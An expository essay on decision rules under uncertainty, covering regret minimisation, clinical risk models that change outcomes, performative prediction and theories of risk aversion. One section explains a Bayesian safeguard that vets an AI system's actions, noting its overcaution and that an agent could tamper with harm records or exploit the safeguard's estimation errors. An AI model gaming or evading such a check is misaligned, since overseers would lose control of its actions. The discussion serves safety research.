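The port can choose between full and reduced operation by minimizing its largest possible regret. The threshold t for this choice is 1/9, or about 11%. Errors of up to 5 percentage points leave it unchanged, because the true frequency may be as far below the forecast as above it. With errors of up to 15 points, the threshold falls to about 7%, because the true frequency can't be below zero but can still be 15 points above the forecast. At a forecast of 8%, for example, the true frequency could be anywhere from 0% to 23%. The port's largest possible regret is about 4.3 if it runs at full capacity and 4 if it cuts back, so it should cut back.

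Minimising regret can lead to a different choice from maximising the worst expected utility. With the imprecise forecast of 5–15%, a port that maximises its worst expected utility reduces operation, because at a true frequency of 15% reduced operation earns 3.9 and full operation only 2.5. But the regret from reduced operation can reach 2.2, when the true frequency is 5%, while the regret from full operation is at most 1.4. A port that minimises regret therefore runs at full capacity. The worst-utility rule is probably better for a port that can't survive a bad average, while minimising regret makes more sense for a port that must also justify missed earnings.

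If the agent knows only that the average error is at most α, some individual errors could be much larger, so the rule becomes more cautious. With an average error of up to 12 points, the port's threshold falls to 4%, while a 12-point limit on every individual error would lower it only to about 10%.

Rothblum and Yona tested these thresholds on trial data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injuries, 23% of whom died within six months. When they trained a risk model on few patients, the cautious threshold improved decisions. With more training data, assuming too large an error greatly reduced clinical utility. In another test, they left out of the model whether patients had suffered a lack of oxygen before or at admission. The model was much less calibrated for the patients who had, and at some thresholds, following its predictions was worse than using no model. The cautious threshold,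 with an assumed average error of 20 points, almost eliminated that harm.

The rule based on the largest individual error often did worse than ignoring miscalibration. High-risk patients were rare, so the measured error for them was large, and the rule applied this error to everyone. An agent therefore needs a reasonable estimate of its forecaster's errors before guarding against them.

### Limits on the probability of harm

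An agent may instead have several complete theories of how the world works, each with its own probability that an action will cause harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose rejecting an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm. They intend this as a safeguard, applied to each action before an AI system takes it.

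If one of the theories is true, the highest probability of harm that any theory gives is at least as high as the true probability. But some theories fit the data so badly that including them would rule out almost any action. Bengio and colleagues therefore rank the theories by posterior probability, which is how plausible each is after a Bayesian update on the data. They keep a theory if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined posterior probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.

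Let P* be the prior probability of the true theory, before any data. If α is below δ × P*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at all times and for every action:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept.

The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true theory's posterior never rises in expectation. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that such a price ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ, since otherwise an investor could expect to profit by waiting for that moment to sell. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior therefore never falls below δ × P*, which is above α, so the theory always stays on the list.

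This result doesn't require independent observations. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the agent can use a simpler rule. It multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory, then uses the theory with the highest product. After enough data, the probability of harm under the chosen theory is at least as high as the true probability, but the guarantee for this rule doesn't specify how much data is enough.

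Both results require that the true theory is on the original list with a positive prior and that the agent can calculate the posteriors exactly. The agent also needs a specification of harm, although it can treat different interpretations of it as different theories.

In the port example, let harm be a storm during full operation. Suppose three theories started out equally plausible and give storm probabilities of 5%, 15% and 40% for a certain kind of day. After some data, they have posteriors of 70%, 25% and 5%. With δ = 10%, α must be below 3.3%, so let it be 3%. All three theories stay, so the limit on the probability of harm is 40%. The average over the theories, weighted by their posteriors, is about 9%. A port that rejects any action with more than a 10% chance of harm would accept full operation if it used the average, but reject it if it used the limit.

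Two more calm days would eliminate the 40% theory, but eliminating the 15% theory too would take about three weeks of calm days. If the 5% theory is true, the port loses an average of 2.2 on each of those days by running a reduced service. The loss increases with the number of theories. With 1,024 equally plausible theories and δ = 10%, α must be below 0.01%, and very implausible theories can then block an action.

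Bengio and colleagues observed this overcaution in a simulated game with 1,024 possible reward rules. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 steps, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. With a small α, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected any, and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed much like a safeguard that used the average over theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The game therefore gives little evidence that the limit's benefits outweigh its added drawbacks in practice.

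It also shows that a limit can hold in most cases and still fail in important ones. With a large α, the safeguard overestimated the probability of harm for most actions but usually underestimated it for actions whose true probability of harm was 50%.

The rejection threshold also matters. Even a safeguard that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted a 10% chance of harm at each step. An agent that took this chance 25 times would have a 93% probability of causing at least one explosion.

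Records of harm can also be wrong. One theory may predict actual harm and another recorded harm, and no data can distinguish them as long as the records are accurate. With a small enough α, the safeguard would probably keep both theories until the first recording error. If the theory that predicts actual harm also counts tampering with the records as harmful, the safeguard could block the first attempt to tamper.

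Bengio and colleagues leave several problems to later work. They do not have an upper bound on how much the safeguard overestimates harm, though they suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help. Exact posteriors are impractical to compute for large sets of theories, so they propose training neural networks to estimate them. The guarantee would then have to allow for errors in those estimates, including errors that an agent finds and exploits while searching for actions the safeguard will accept.

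## When the chosen action changes the outcome

The theorem about calibrated forecasts assumes that the chosen action doesn't affect the outcome, just as closing a port doesn't stop a storm. This assumption usually fails in medicine, because doctors treat patients to change what happens to them.

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted and low-risk patients treated at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount that one program learned the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. The low forecast was correct only as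 long as they kept getting that care, so using it to send them home would have made it wrong.

The researchers judged the project's most accurate models, which were neural networks, too risky to use on patients because nobody could inspect them for other patterns of this kind. They used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct the weight by hand. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on data from the same project, covering 14,199 patients, and found the asthma pattern again. They suspect that early or aggressive care also explains why chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower risk.

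### A calibrated forecast that does harm

The numbers in this table are invented. Half of the patients have asthma, and each forecast equals the death rate under current care.

| Patients | Current care | Forecast | Death rate in hospital | Death rate at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Hospital | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| No asthma | Home | 12% | 6% | 12% |

The forecasts are calibrated. Suppose a death has a utility of −100 and a hospital stay −8. If the hospital assumes the forecast holds whatever it does, an asthma patient has an expected utility of −13 in hospital and −5 at home, and a patient without asthma has −20 and −12. The hospital's best response is to send everyone home, because it thinks care can't change the outcome and so counts only the −8 for a stay. Asthma patients then average −25 instead of the expected −5. The overall average falls from −12.5 under current care to −18.5,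 although the hospital expected it to rise to −8.5.

The pneumonia project instead planned to treat the forecast as a patient's risk at home and admit patients whose forecast was above some threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the hospital would send the asthma patients home and admit the others, for an average of −19.5.

A port could make a similar mistake if it used a forecast of accidents instead of storms. If the port has always closed during storms, stormy days have the fewest accidents, so a calibrated forecast would make them look like the safest days to open.

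### Three forecasts for the same patient

Write X for a patient's record, A for the action taken and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 for a death. Three different forecasts are easy to confuse:

- under current practice, P(Y = 1 | X = x) is the death rate among similar patients, whatever care they received
- given an observed action, P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a) is the death rate among similar patients who received a
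- under intervention, P(Yₐ = 1 | X = x) is the death rate if all similar patients received a, where Yₐ is a patient's outcome under a.

To compare actions, a doctor needs a forecast of what would happen under each one. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, explain that most clinical models don't provide these forecasts. For example, British doctors use the QRISK3 model to decide who should start taking statins, but its developers ignored the statins that people began taking during the study. Its forecasts therefore describe risk under current practice, and a low forecast may partly reflect the treatment that similar patients received.

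Adding the treatment to the model as a predictor doesn't necessarily help. The PREDICT model, built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, gives one 75-year-old smoker on blood pressure medication a 15% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. If we change the entry for medication to "no", the forecast drops to 11%. Van Geloven and colleagues warn that the lower forecast is no reason for her to stop taking the medication. People on the medication are more likely to have had a diagnosis of hypertension, which the model leaves out.

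Invented numbers can reproduce both figures. Suppose half of the people with her record have had such a diagnosis. Medication lowers their risk from 20% to 16% and the other half's from 10% to 6%. If doctors prescribe it to 90% of the diagnosed and 10% of the rest, those who take it have an average risk of 15%, and those who don't have an average of 11%. But the forecasts under intervention are reversed, because the average risk would be 11% if everyone took the medication and 15% if nobody did.

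The forecast given an observed action equals the forecast under intervention if the record includes everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. But adding predictors can also distort an action's apparent effect. In a study of 17 million British adults, smokers appeared less likely to die of COVID-19 than non-smokers, partly because the model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking can cause. The study warned against interpreting this result causally, but van Geloven and colleagues report that France nearly excluded smokers from its shielding policies.

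### Forecasts that make themselves come true

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. To reduce overtreatment, the centre begins to reserve the therapy for those its model predicts are most likely to survive six months. The model correctly gives patients with fast-growing tumours a lower chance of surviving that long. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws the therapy from the patients who benefit most.

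Suppose that, with radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive six months. Without it, only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours do. If the groups are equally large, a new policy of withholding radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours lowers overall survival from 50% to 40%. Yet the model scores better on a standard measure called the AUC, which rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

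The formal setup has one yes-or-no feature, such as fast growth, and one treatment. In the past, either everyone or no one received the treatment. The new policy gives it to patients whose forecast is above a threshold. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if a group's outcomes get worse. They prove two results:

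- If the treatment raises the chance of the predicted outcome in both groups, the model is self-fulfilling.
- The model is harmful if the policy withdraws the treatment from a group it helps, or introduces it in a group it hurts.

Reserving a treatment for patients with a good forecast of survival therefore meets both conditions if the treatment helps everyone and everyone used to get it, no matter how accurate the model was on past data. Conversely, a model's AUC can fall because the model is helping patients. If doctors give an effective preventive drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, those patients have fewer heart attacks and the AUC falls. A hospital that abandoned the model because of its lower AUC would be harming its patients.

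A calibration check would detect the change at the cancer centre, since only 20% of patients with a 40% forecast now survive. But the preventive drug would also make the forecasts wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, either the treatment doesn't change or the change has no effect on the outcome. In their setup, each forecast belongs to one group, so calibration before deployment means the forecast equals that group's survival rate under the old policy, and calibration afterwards means it equals the rate under the new one. Both can be true only if the two rates are the same.

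They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, which goes slightly too far. Continued calibration isn't evidence that anyone lives longer, but if radiotherapy made no difference to survival for one group, withdrawing it would leave the forecasts calibrated and spare those patients the side effects.

### Performative prediction

Forecasts can also change outcomes in banking, traffic and elections. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

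"Performative Prediction" distinguishes two aims, performative stability and performative optimality. A model is stable if, on the data that results from using it, no other model has a lower loss. A model is optimal if it has the lowest loss when we judge each model on the data that its own use would produce.

In one of their examples, with numbers filled in, the event happens 60% of the time if the forecaster announces 50%, and each further percentage point in the forecast adds a quarter of a point to the frequency. A forecaster who retrains on the results announces 60%, then 62.5%, and approaches 63.3%, which is stable and calibrated because forecast and frequency agree there. But announcing 70% gives a lower expected squared error, 0.230 instead of 0.232, even though the event then happens only 65% of the time. Exaggerating makes the event more predictable, so a proper scoring rule no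 longer guarantees that an honest forecast gets the best expected score.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex, and if small changes to the model have only small effects on the data. Many real decisions, such as a school's decision to give extra help to every student below a cutoff, don't meet these conditions.

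Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, removes the condition on the data when forecasts affect outcomes but not which cases arise. Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them. Perdomo shows that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n over n cases. The method uses an algorithm that stays calibrated even when an adversary chooses the outcomes, since people reacting to a forecast can't do more damage than an adversary. For each new case, the forecaster picks one of the algorithm's earlier forecasting rules at random.

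Calibrated forecasts can still have the highest possible expected error when they influence the outcome. In Perdomo's example, an event happens one percentage point more often than forecast if the forecast is at most 50%, and one point less often if it is higher, so no single forecast is correct. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more is calibrated if the calibration check treats the two forecasts as the same. The event then happens about half the time, and the expected squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible here. If the forecaster always announced 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time and the expected squared error would be 0.01. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) also found that stable models can have the highest possible loss.

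### A forecast for every action

Part of the theorem about calibrated forecasts still holds when the action changes the outcome. If a forecast is calibrated on the outcomes that follow from using it, the agent knows how much utility to expect on average. But the agent can't tell whether another policy would have been better, because another policy would have changed how often each outcome occurs.

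Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, recover the rest by having the forecaster announce a probability for each action. The agent best-responds by choosing the action with the highest expected utility under that action's own forecast. Two conditions are enough for this to be optimal:

- The agent's average utility from best-responding equals the average calculated from the forecasts.
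- The same is true of every rival policy in some class, if the agent were to follow it instead.

The proof is one line:

actual utility of best-responding = its forecast utility ≥ forecast utility of the rival = actual utility of the rival.

The inequality holds because the best response maximises forecast utility. If each equality is off by at most ε, the agent loses at most 2ε. In the invented hospital example, correct forecasts for both actions would lead the hospital to keep its current policy, which averages −12.5.

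Forecasts can be right on average about each action and still lead to poor choices. Suppose there are two equally common types of patient and two treatments, and each treatment works for 80% of one type and 20% of the other. Forecasts of 50% for both treatments are right on average about each, but they give a doctor no reason to match treatments to patients, which would raise the success rate from 50% to 80%. They also violate the condition on rival policies, because they imply a success rate of only 50% for matching. Kim and Perdomo show that a simple logistic regression makes this mistake even with data from a randomised trial, because neither the type nor the treatment predicts success on its own.

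Their algorithm finds forecasts that meet both conditions for many utility functions at once, including those of agents who want opposite outcomes. It needs data in which the actions were chosen at random.

### Actions that nobody has tried

We check calibration by comparing forecasts with observed frequencies, so we can't check forecasts for an action nobody has taken. If every asthma patient has gone to hospital, a forecaster can announce a 1% or a 60% death rate for asthma patients at home, and there are no outcomes to check either forecast against. A hospital that plans for the worst case would keep admitting these patients. That is sensible here, but the hospital never finds out what would happen at home.

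A wrong forecast can therefore last indefinitely. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of a model that excludes patients from a form of artificial lung support if their predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The technology may improve enough to save some of them, but nobody notices because these patients never receive it.

The researchers in the pneumonia project could use medical knowledge to correct the asthma weight, but they couldn't determine from their data how much to change it. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk on the case, doctors thought that asthma patients probably also noticed breathing problems sooner and sought help earlier. Some of that advantage might remain if they were treated at home.

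A randomised trial provides the missing frequencies. When a coin flip decides who gets which treatment, the patients in each group are alike on average, so the forecast given an observed action equals the forecast under intervention. With the invented death rates of 5% and 25%, a trial with 50 asthma patients in each group would probably detect the difference, but about ten more patients would die than if all had gone to hospital. Caruana and colleagues note that randomising care for this purpose is usually unethical.

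Experimenting is easier to justify when the actions seem about equally good. In the same example, sending an asthma patient home lowers utility by 12 units, while admitting a patient without asthma lowers it by only 2. A hospital could also randomise a small share of its decisions, but if it sent home 1% of its asthma patients, it would need 5,000 asthma patients to observe 50 who were sent home.

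To test a model that is ready for use, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomises caregivers instead of patients. Some caregivers get access to the model and others don't, and the difference in their patients' outcomes shows whether using it helps. Such a trial doesn't check the forecast for an action that caregivers in both groups avoid.

Without a trial, hospitals can look at patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast, a possibility raised in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026). But the doctors may have treated these patients because they saw hopeful signs that weren't in the record. Their survival rate could then be higher than the other patients' would be with treatment, for the same reason that the blood pressure medication looked harmful.

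## Is risk aversion rational once beliefs are calibrated?

After enough years of storm records, a port may have no reason to doubt that a 10% forecast means a 10% chance. If it still runs a reduced service on those days, it gives up an average payoff of 0.4 a day to make the worst case milder. Many decision theorists would call that irrational if the payoffs already measure how good each result is for the port. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two kinds of argument for maximising expected utility, one from axioms about preferences and one from what happens in the long run.

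### The axioms behind expected utility

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known axioms in 1944. They concern preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with their probabilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the following must hold for any lotteries A, B and C:

- Completeness: the agent prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent.
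- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a chance p of A with C otherwise is at least as good as a chance p of B with C otherwise, and the reverse also holds.

An agent that satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) chooses as if it gave each outcome a utility and maximised the probability-weighted average. Critics have challenged completeness by citing goods that seem impossible to compare, and continuity by citing outcomes of infinite value, but the dispute about risk is over independence.

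Suppose the port prefers reduced to full operation on a day with a 10% forecast, and a coin toss will decide whether the authorities shut it tomorrow, whatever it plans. Independence implies that the port should still plan a reduced service in case it stays open. If the authorities shut it, the plan makes no difference, and if they don't, the port faces the original choice, in which it prefers reduced operation. Opponents of the axiom reply that C can matter even when it is the same in both lotteries, because it changes the overall spread of results. The CVaR-maximising agent in the earlier coin game violated independence in this way, because it preferred the gamble to a sure 0 only when each was combined with an even chance of 100.

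The axioms allow a lot of caution about money. A port with the exponential utility function satisfies all four, even though it rates full operation on a day with a 10% forecast as no better than a sure loss of 5. But once the utilities are fixed, the axioms rule out any further penalty for spread, such as the one that comes from maximising the CVaR of utility.

How much this rules out depends on what a utility is. On one view, utilities are numbers assigned so that an agent's choices maximize their probability-weighted average. The −40 in the port's table would then already include the port's dislike of gambling, and adjusting for risk again would count that dislike twice. On another view, the −40 measures how bad the loss is, regardless of what the port chooses, and the port's attitude to risk remains an open question.

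### What 100 days do for the port

The long-run argument doesn't depend on the axioms. If the port faces the same choice many times and the days are independent, the policy with the higher average almost certainly has the higher total. Full operation earns 4 more than reduced operation on a calm day and 32 less on a stormy one, so over 100 days it earns more in total if at most 11 are stormy.

| Days with a 10% forecast | Chance that full operation ends ahead |
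|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 100 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 89% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

After 100 such days, the port would still have a 30% chance of regretting full operation. This is higher than the chance for a single day because full operation does better whenever there is no storm, but the rare loss is eight times as large as the usual gain.

Even this depends on the days being independent. In the earlier example, storms hit 5% of days in half the years and 15% in the other half. Full operation then has only a 58% chance of ending ahead over 100 days, and that chance approaches 50% as the number of days grows. The expected totals are still 500 and 460, but repetition no longer makes the option with the better average almost certain to end ahead.

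The stakes also need to be similar from day to day. If one day's payoffs are 100 times larger than the others', a storm on that day puts full operation about 3,200 behind, and the other 99 days can't make up the difference. If a single storm at full operation would bankrupt the port, running at full operation would keep it open for about 10 days on average and earn about 50 in total, compared with 460 from a reduced service. A port that maximises expected utility would already choose the reduced service, provided it counts the lost future income as part of the loss.

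### Samuelson's colleague

The economist Paul Samuelson offered his lunch companions a bet on a coin toss, to win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take 100 such bets. With 100 bets, he would have had a better than 99.9% chance of coming out ahead. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson nevertheless argues that the colleague's two answers are inconsistent for someone who maximises expected utility.

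He proved that an agent that would refuse a bet at every level of wealth it might reach must also refuse any sequence of such bets. Suppose the agent has already made 99 of 100 such bets. Whatever it has won or lost, it would rather not make the last one, so it prefers 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, it prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

The port with the exponential utility function would rather close than operate fully on a day with a 10% chance of a storm, whatever its reserves. Over 100 such days, if they are independent, full operation gains 500 on average and loses money less than once in 1,000 runs. Yet this port values the sequence no more than a sure loss of about 500, because the rare runs with many storms dominate its average utility.

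Samuelson notes that his theorem doesn't apply if a bet becomes acceptable at higher wealth. Full operation is such a bet for a port with logarithmic utility. In these cases, someone who refuses one bet can sometimes accept many like it without being inconsistent.

He also rejects the rule of choosing whatever will probably leave you better off, which is how the table above compares the two policies. Someone following it would accept a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million. The rule can also produce circular preferences. Let X be slightly more likely to bring a small gain than a large loss, let Y be no change, and let Z be slightly more likely to bring a small loss than a large gain. Someone following the rule would prefer X to Y and Y to Z, but also Z to X, because X does better than Z only when X brings its small gain and Z its small loss,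 which happens about a quarter of the time.

Repetition reduces risk when the total risk is shared. Samuelson points out that an insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles its largest possible loss, and that each owner's risk falls only when more owners share the total. His colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $1 against $2. Likewise, if 100 ports with independent weather pool their results and each takes a hundredth, the port with exponential utility values its share of full operation as much as a sure gain of about 4.9 a day. That is more than it would get from pooled reduced operation, so with the same utility function it now prefers to run at full capacity.

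### Rabin's theorem and small bets

If independence holds, an agent can be risk-averse about money only because its utility function is curved. The economist Matthew Rabin's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) shows that curvature is a very implausible explanation for refusing modest bets. In one of his cases, which the philosopher Lara Buchak recounts in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, a person would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth. That person must then also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount at all.

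A short calculation shows why. Refusing the small bet means that the next $110 is worth no more to the person than the last $100. Because utility is concave, the last $100 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the last $110. Each further $110 is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as the $110 below it. If the last $110 is worth 1 unit, all possible gains together are worth at most

10/11 + (10/11)² + (10/11)³ + … = 10 units.

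Each successive $110 lost is worth at least 1.1 times the one before it, so losing $990 reduces utility by at least 1 + 1.1 + … + 1.1⁸, or about 13.6 units. No prize is large enough to make up for that loss.

The port has the same problem. Even with the smallest exponential coefficient that makes it cut back on a 10% day, it would refuse a coin flip between losing 190 and winning a billion. It earns 190 in 19 calm days at full capacity.

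A port can avoid this if it becomes less cautious as it gets richer. With logarithmic utility and reserves of 280, it still cuts back on a 10% day, but it would accept an even chance of losing 190 or gaining about 600. Limiting the caution to a certain range of wealth doesn't always help, though. In another of Rabin's cases, someone refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 only while their wealth is below $350,000. At $340,000, they must still turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

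One can read the theorem as advice to be almost risk-neutral when the stakes are small, or as evidence that people reasonably care about something that expected utility leaves out. Giving up expected utility doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, because *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that similar arguments apply to non-expected utility theories in general.

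Whitmeyer (2025), in *Calibrating the Subjective*, replies that Rabin takes the probabilities as given. If they are the agent's own, a refusal may reflect doubt about winning. Whitmeyer proves that a risk-averse agent who refuses a bet at a range of wealth levels must refuse another bet only if its possible loss is at least as large and its ratio of gain to loss is no better.

For example, a risk-neutral person who thinks the chance of winning is 47% will refuse to risk $100 for $110, because the expected loss of $53 is larger than the expected gain of $51.70. This refusal doesn't imply anything absurd about larger bets. The same person will risk $1,000 for $1,200 with the same chance of winning.

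This reply gives little help to an agent with a calibrated forecast, because once the agent accepts that the probability is 50%, it can't explain its refusal by believing the probability is 47%. It could still say that money is worth more to it in the state where it loses, as it might be for a port that needs cash most after a storm. Whitmeyer's theorem allows this explanation. Without it, the agent faces Rabin's problem again.

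### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak keeps utilities and probabilities and adds a third element, the agent's attitude to risk. For a gamble that gives utility u₁ or a higher utility u₂, with probability p of the higher one, expected utility is

u₁ + p × (u₂ − u₁).

The agent gets at least u₁ and has a chance p of improving on it. Risk-weighted expected utility replaces p with r(p):

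u₁ + r(p) × (u₂ − u₁).

The risk function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls. With more than two outcomes, the agent ranks them from worst to best and weights each step up by r of the probability of getting at least that far:

u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P(at least u₃)) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, the agent gives bad outcomes extra weight. With r(p) = p², a coin flip between $0 and $100 is worth $25 to someone who values money linearly. On a day with a 10% storm forecast, r(0.9) = 0.81, and the port's scores are:

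- full operation: −40 + 0.81 × 50 = 0.5
- reduced operation: −8 + 0.81 × 14 = 3.34
- closure: 0

The port chooses reduced operation even though its utilities and forecast are unchanged. It gives the storm a weight of 19%, so it acts almost like the manager who doubles every forecast, and it would also close on a 30% day. But it still believes the chance of a storm is 10%, so no storm record can show that the weight is wrong.

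Economists developed formulas of this kind in the 1980s, and CVaR belongs to the same family, with an r that is zero up to 1 − α and then rises in a straight line. Buchak mainly adds the claim that rational people may choose their own r. In her view, r describes how someone pursues their aims, for instance by securing something decent or by keeping open the chance of something excellent. It is neither a belief nor a desire, so two people can agree about every probability and every utility and still have different r. Expected utility theory requires everyone to have the same r, and she sees no reason why rationality should demand that.

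### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known case in 1953. Ahmed's review, *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, presents it using a whole number drawn at random from 1 to 100. The scores below use r(p) = p² and assumed utilities of 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million.

| Gamble | Number 1 | Numbers 2–11 | Numbers 12–100 | Risk-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
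| L1 | $0 | $5 million | $0 | 0.0200 |
| L2 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 | 0.0121 |
| L3 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million | 0.9901 |
| L4 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | 1.0000 |

Most people prefer L1 to L2, because the chance of winning is nearly the same and the prize is much larger. They also prefer L4 to L3, because L4 makes the million certain. No utility function can produce both preferences. Preferring L1 requires

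0.1 × u($5m) + 0.01 × u($0) > 0.11 × u($1m),

and preferring L4 requires the opposite inequality. Independence is what connects the two choices. The numbers from 12 to 100 pay the same within each pair, so by that axiom they shouldn't affect the choice, and without them the two pairs are identical.

With r(p) = p², both preferences fit as long as $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much as $1 million. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Risk and Rationality* lists two other responses, both of which Buchak rejects. One is to call the common choices irrational. The other is to redescribe the outcomes, so that winning nothing after turning down a sure $1 million is worse than just winning nothing. This makes the choices consistent with the axiom, but if any feeling about a gamble can become part of its outcome, the axiom no longer rules out much.

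### Paying to avoid information

Critics usually object that such agents act against their own interests over time. Suppose an agent with the scores in the table will learn whether the number is above 11 before choosing between L3 and L4. If it is, both gambles pay $1 million. If it isn't, L4 pays a sure $1 million, worth 1, while L3 gives a 10/11 chance of $5 million, worth 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65, so the agent chooses L3. The information therefore leaves it with L3, which it ranks below L4 beforehand. If its utility is linear up to $1 million, it would pay up to $9,900 not to be told. An agent that maximises expected utility never pays to avoid information that it is free to ignore.

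An agent that doesn't foresee its change of mind can also lose money for certain. Suppose it owns L3 and pays $5,000 to exchange it for L4. If it then learns that the number is 11 or lower, it pays another $5,000 to swap the sure million for the gamble. Whatever the number is, the agent ends up with L3's payout minus $5,000 or $10,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 1988 proof by Peter Hammond that agents who don't maximise expected utility must either be inconsistent over time or let something other than consequences affect their choices.

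Buchak has defended two ways for the agent to avoid the loss. It can predict its later choice and plan around that choice, in which case it never pays the first $5,000. Or it can decide on L4 at the start and stick to that plan. The first policy leaves it willing to pay to avoid information. The second doesn't, but the agent must then turn down a gamble it prefers at the time. An agent that can't make binding plans therefore has a reason to maximise expected utility, but it is harder to see why an agent that can keep to a plan should give up its attitude to risk.

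A related charge is that the agent is open to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. But the formula applies to everything the agent holds, not to each bet alone. Suppose the agent values money linearly, has r(p) = p², and holds two tickets, one paying $100 if a fair coin lands heads and the other paying $100 if it lands tails. Selling one ticket for $26 would reduce the value of its holdings from $100 to $51, so it should refuse. If it instead valued each ticket alone, at $25, it would sell both for $26 each and give up a certain $100 for $52. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, responds to James Joyce on Dutch books and to Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg on the Allais choices.

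Valuing everything together causes another difficulty, because each day at the port is part of a larger gamble. With r(p) = p², the score of a gamble equals the average of the worse of two independent tries. Over a year of 365 independent days, each with a 10% forecast, the score is about 1,660 for full operation every day and 1,630 for reduced operation every day. The port would therefore cut back if it scored each day separately but run at full capacity if it scored the whole year. Strictly speaking, outcomes should include everything that matters to the agent, which favours scoring the year or an even longer period. Doing so removes much of the case for caution on an ordinary day, but not the case for caution about rare, very large losses.

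The theory is still developing. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) starts from the fact that an outcome's weight depends on its own probability and on the probability of getting a strictly better outcome.

### Why probabilities are a guide at all

A storm either happens or it doesn't, so it isn't obvious why a 10% forecast should guide anyone's choice. Höltgen (2024), in *Practical foundations for probability*, bases an answer on calibration over finite sets of cases. Forecasts are calibrated on a set if they add up to the number of events that occur in it. If this holds for every set of cases with the same utility at stake, the agent can calculate in advance how often it will receive each utility.

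With calibrated forecasts, maximising expected utility gives the highest total utility, as in the theorem about averages, but you can also aim at some other feature of the distribution of outcomes. In Höltgen's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs 1 and getting wet without one costs 3. To maximise the total, you take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. To make sure you never lose 3, you take it whenever the chance is above zero. The same calibrated forecasts support both policies and don't determine which goal you should have.

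Höltgen also considers why past calibration should tell us anything about future cases. Suppose a forecaster's average error over a large population of cases is 20 percentage points. At most about 10% of possible 200-case samples would show an error below 5 points, and at most about 0.4% of 500-case samples would. A badly calibrated forecaster is therefore unlikely to get a good record by luck, provided the sample isn't biased.

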